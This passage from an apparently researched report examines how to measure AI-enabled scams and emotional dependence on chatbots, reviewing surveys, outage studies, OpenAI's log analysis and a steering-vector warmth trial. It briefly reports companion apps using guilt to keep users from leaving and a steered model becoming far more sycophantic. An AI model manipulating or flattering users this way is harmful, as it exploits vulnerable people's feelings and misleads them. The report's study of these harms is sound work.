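They don't describe the same customers, though. BioCatch also sells fraud detection, so some of the increase could come from its systems catching more attempts. Its figure doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and a bank's systems wouldn't normally detect a target who stopped replying before money came up.

AI companies could count some of the missing attempts, but so far they have mostly published individual cases. Their data would also have to cover how potential victims use AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI found people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AI prevents more fraud than it causes, because one request from a scammer might produce a message for hundreds of targets, while a customer's request usually concerns a single message.

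Investigators could get a better estimate by following a sample of one gang's conversations from the first message to any payment. OpenAI's July 2026 investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, so some of the necessary cooperation already exists. If banks also joined in, investigators could find out how many people the gang approached, how many paid and how much they lost. That would give *N*, *p* and *L* for one network, including the failed attempts that official figures leave out.

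Researchers would still have to estimate how many people the same gang would have approached without AI. Insiders are probably the best source. Researchers could ask them how many conversations each worker handled before and after the compound adopted ChatGPT, and whether the managers then cut staff or went after more victims.

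## Emotional dependence as a test of combined measurement

Emotional dependence on a chatbot involves no crime and often no financial loss, so researchers have to decide what counts as harm before they can measure it. A person can reasonably be defined as emotionally dependent if they need an AI system to cope with their feelings, become distressed without it, and keep using it even when doing so damages other parts of their life.

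A widower who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening uses it frequently. If he would be sad to lose it, he is attached to it. If he has few people to talk to, he may be lonely, but he was probably lonely before he installed it. If he sleeps better after a conversation, he benefits from the support. All of this can be true of someone who isn't dependent. He would have a problem if he couldn't relax on evenings when the service was down, and had stopped returning his daughter's calls because he preferred the chatbot.

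### What the scales count

Researchers draw these lines in different places. The LLM-D12 questionnaire, which *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) adapts for Spanish speakers, measures "relationship dependency" partly by whether people agree that the model "helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". The widower would agree whether or not he was dependent, so the scale counts a benefit as a symptom. Statistically, this statement fits the rest of its group better than the one about sharing details of one's private life (coefficients of 0.64 and 0.54). But statements that fit together well could still all be measuring comfort rather than dependence.

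The inventory in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) measures more than emotional reliance, which is only one of its six parts. Another is seeking closeness to the AI. Someone could therefore get a high total score with strong attachment but little reliance.

Reading conversations doesn't remove the ambiguity. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes dependence as often appearing when users increasingly turn to AI companions for support or reassurance. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". That could be a sign of dependence, or of loneliness that the AI was relieving.

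Habit is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, so a measure based on habit alone would rank the games as more dangerous.

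### A survey and an outage

AISI asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. In the past year 33% had done so, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same survey that 68% of these users had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and only 5% a product designed for companionship, so a study of companion apps alone would miss most of this use.

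The survey's figures on daily use are evidence of exposure, not dependence. The national figures may also be lower than the survey's, because the respondents were signing up for a paid trial that involved talking to an AI. They matched the census on age, gender and race, but people who dislike chatbots were probably less likely to join.

AISI also studied what happens when people lose access. The Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where users talk to AI characters, has about 2.5 million members and normally gets about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June, this rose to about 1,000 an hour. Many posts during outages described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and restlessness, or changes in behaviour, such as lost sleep and neglected responsibilities.

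An outage is a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens, and it cuts off both devoted and casual users. It provides good evidence that losing access caused the surge in posts, but weaker evidence of dependence, since people post during any outage to ask whether others have the same problem, and some who write about withdrawal are joking. Researchers could allow for this by comparing the posts with those made when a popular video game goes offline.

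The posts show very little about people who didn't post. Even if a different person wrote each of the 1,000 posts, their authors would make up only 0.04% of the forum's members. The rest may not have minded the outage, or they may have been too upset or ashamed to write anything. Many users of the service also never visit the forum. The posts therefore suggest a rough minimum for the number of distressed users, but no maximum. Character.AI could get a better estimate by sending a short questionnaire to a random sample of the people who tried to log in during the outage.

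Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, studied lasting changes instead of outages. They compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew an AI companion, and analysed Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. For each day, they used classifiers to estimate, for example, the share of posts that expressed anxiety. In simplified form, their model is

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \lambda x_t + \theta D_t + \psi D_t t$$

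*t* is the number of days since the change, *y* is the measure of distress, *x* is the same measure in unrelated forums, and *D* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The terms *α* and *βt* continue the earlier trend, *θ* is the immediate jump, and *ψ* is any later change in the trend. The unrelated forums, such as one about films, help account for events that upset everyone.

Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped when the change took effect. Several reactions, including suicidal thoughts and loneliness, were stronger when the company removed something that had sustained the relationship, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025. This suggests people were reacting to a loss as well as an inconvenience.

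The average jump probably overstates the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included a case only if users lost their companion completely or the change had already provoked a documented negative reaction. A disruption can also change who posts. If anxious members post more that day and contented ones post less, the share of anxious posts rises even if nobody has become more anxious.

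### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Company logs include people who never post in public. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined an analysis of such logs with a randomised trial. The researchers ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations so that nobody had to read them. The classifiers flagged signs such as loneliness, affection for the model and possible dependence on it for emotional support.

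The researchers focused on people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users they examined closely rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. An average across all users would have hidden the top tenth, who triggered the classifiers regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations.

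The team also surveyed 4,076 users and could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 power users. In this group, people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers work. But the team can't tell from the logs whether a person's conversations became more emotional because of the model or because of something else, such as a divorce.

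The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 completed it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and could use it for longer if they wanted. Separate questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

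In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that neither the chatbot version nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary). Large average differences are therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed small ones.

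People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. They chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or a lonely month may have led them to use it more.

The null result is safer to rely on than Phang and colleagues' summary of the trial, which appears to contradict it. The summary links both voice versions to less loneliness and less dependence than text, after controlling for time spent. But participants decided how much time to spend after being assigned a version, and the version may have influenced that decision. For example, perhaps only very lonely people will type to a chatbot for an hour a day, while moderately lonely people will talk to an engaging voice for that long. Among people who spend an hour a day, voice users would then be less lonely than text users even if the voice had helped nobody. Comparing people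 who spent equal time therefore loses the protection of random assignment.

The trial has other weaknesses. It had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show why participants as a whole ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, when some could already have developed. And 61% of recruits didn't finish, perhaps for different reasons in different groups.

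### A dial inside the model

Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, wanted to vary the chatbot's warmth as precisely as a drug trial varies a dose. They did this by changing the model's internal calculations:

1. They defined *relationship-seeking* behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. Language models then wrote thousands of example prompts, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it.
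2. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers trained another list of numbers, a *steering vector*, for layer 31 of the freely downloadable model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding it made the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.
3. They multiplied the vector by a number, *λ*, to set the dose. If *h* is the original list of activations and *v* the steering vector, the model continues its calculation with
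$$h' = h + \lambda v$$
The five doses in the trial were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
4. They asked 297 people to rate conversations at different doses. Perceived warmth rose steadily with the dose, while the text remained coherent.
5. They randomly assigned 1,996 UK adults to a dose, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

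A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can override it. When simulated users asked for a different style, models given such instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model changed by less than 0.25. This test used doses of −1.5 and 1.5, so the weaker doses in the trial may have been easier to override.

Besides changing warmth, the vector raised the model's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 37% to 89% between those same extreme doses. Some of the effects that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore come from sycophancy.

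| Outcome after or during the month | Warm doses minus cold doses |
|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm models' advantage in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of the week increased. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may partly reflect an ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

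Attachment was strongest at a dose of 0.5 and weaker at 1, where the model may have seemed too friendly. On an automated scale, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. Developers who keep making models warmer could therefore increase attachment without intending to.

The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", because their sadness tended to rise while their liking fell. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the 23% observed. The 23% is therefore not a measure of how many people became dependent.

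The differences between randomly assigned groups are more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who had a warm model than among those who had a cold one, or one additional person for every 23. It was about nine points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, or one additional person for every 11.

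The result for health is unusually precise, making even a small average effect of warmth unlikely at five to ten minutes a day for a month. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06 SD). Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one session with the AI, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was better off. Emotional conversations may therefore have replaced something more beneficial without doing direct harm. This explanation is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

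### Later studies and the role of time

Two studies from September 2026 help to test these results. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days. The study randomly assigned each person to an AI that remembered earlier conversations, had a profile of them based on a questionnaire, or knew nothing about them. How close people felt to the AI depended less on personalisation than on repeated use. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that memory had little effect on most outcomes. But everyone in the newer study had five sessions, so it did not randomise the amount of use, and answering the same questions every day could have caused some of the change in closeness.

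Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. More intense use at the start predicted more intense use later, which went with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. The link is small. A one-SD increase in later intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people, which in turn went with lower well-being at a rate of 0.15 SD per SD:

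$$-0.17 \times 0.15 \approx -0.03 \text{ SD}$$

The researchers measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't establish which came first. For example, someone may turn to a chatbot after losing friends. About a quarter of the people they reached had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others. Evidently, many people can give up companionship with an AI.

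The studies show that a model's manner can increase attachment within weeks, and that heavy voluntary use tends to accompany poorer well-being. The findings differ on whether that attachment leads to poorer well-being. The OpenAI and MIT researchers found that a more engaging voice had no significant effect on dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased sadness at parting. The second trial had more participants and a stronger contrast between conditions, and it measured sadness at parting, which is much milder than dependence.

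### When people say one thing and do another

Kirk and colleagues checked participants' answers against their behaviour. At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI or finish immediately for the same pay. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who did not (66 points against 36), so self-report and behaviour agreed in that respect.

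The two measures diverged on the effect of warmth. People with warm models reported more sadness than people with cold ones but were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest model. Some of them may have done so out of politeness. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after only one session.

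Neither measure is clearly better, because people can give the rating they think they ought to feel and can say goodbye only to be polite. It would be more useful to measure behaviour closer to the definition of dependence, such as whether participants look for another AI companion after the trial or turn down an evening with friends to keep talking to this one. With permission, researchers could use participants' phones to record whether they look for another companion.

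### Rare harm and children

The worst reported cases, including the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, are far more serious than anything in these trials. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial could press a button to report harm, and used it only for technical problems. But even if none of the 1,996 people suffered severe harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, by the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people. A trial would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

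Trials also remove some of the conditions in which severe harm is most likely. Sessions of five to ten minutes don't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot all night. Researchers monitor participants and explain the risks to them, whereas companies may try to keep users talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when users tried to leave. Researchers have good ethical reasons to protect volunteers, but these protections mean a reassuring average can't be applied to an unsupervised user in crisis.

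Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and their results may not hold for children, whose friendships and ways of coping are still developing. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17, and found that they commonly began using chatbots for emotional support. These posts show how a problem can develop, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

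Company decisions can substitute for experiments that an ethics board would probably reject, such as assigning children to an AI designed to make them attached. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Users who had just turned 18 kept their access, while others a few months younger lost it. Since the two groups are otherwise similar, researchers could estimate how losing access affected the younger group by comparing their sleep, school attendance and use of mental health services. The comparison would need Character.AI's cooperation, families' consent and reliable ages, and would have to account for anything else that changes when people turn 18.
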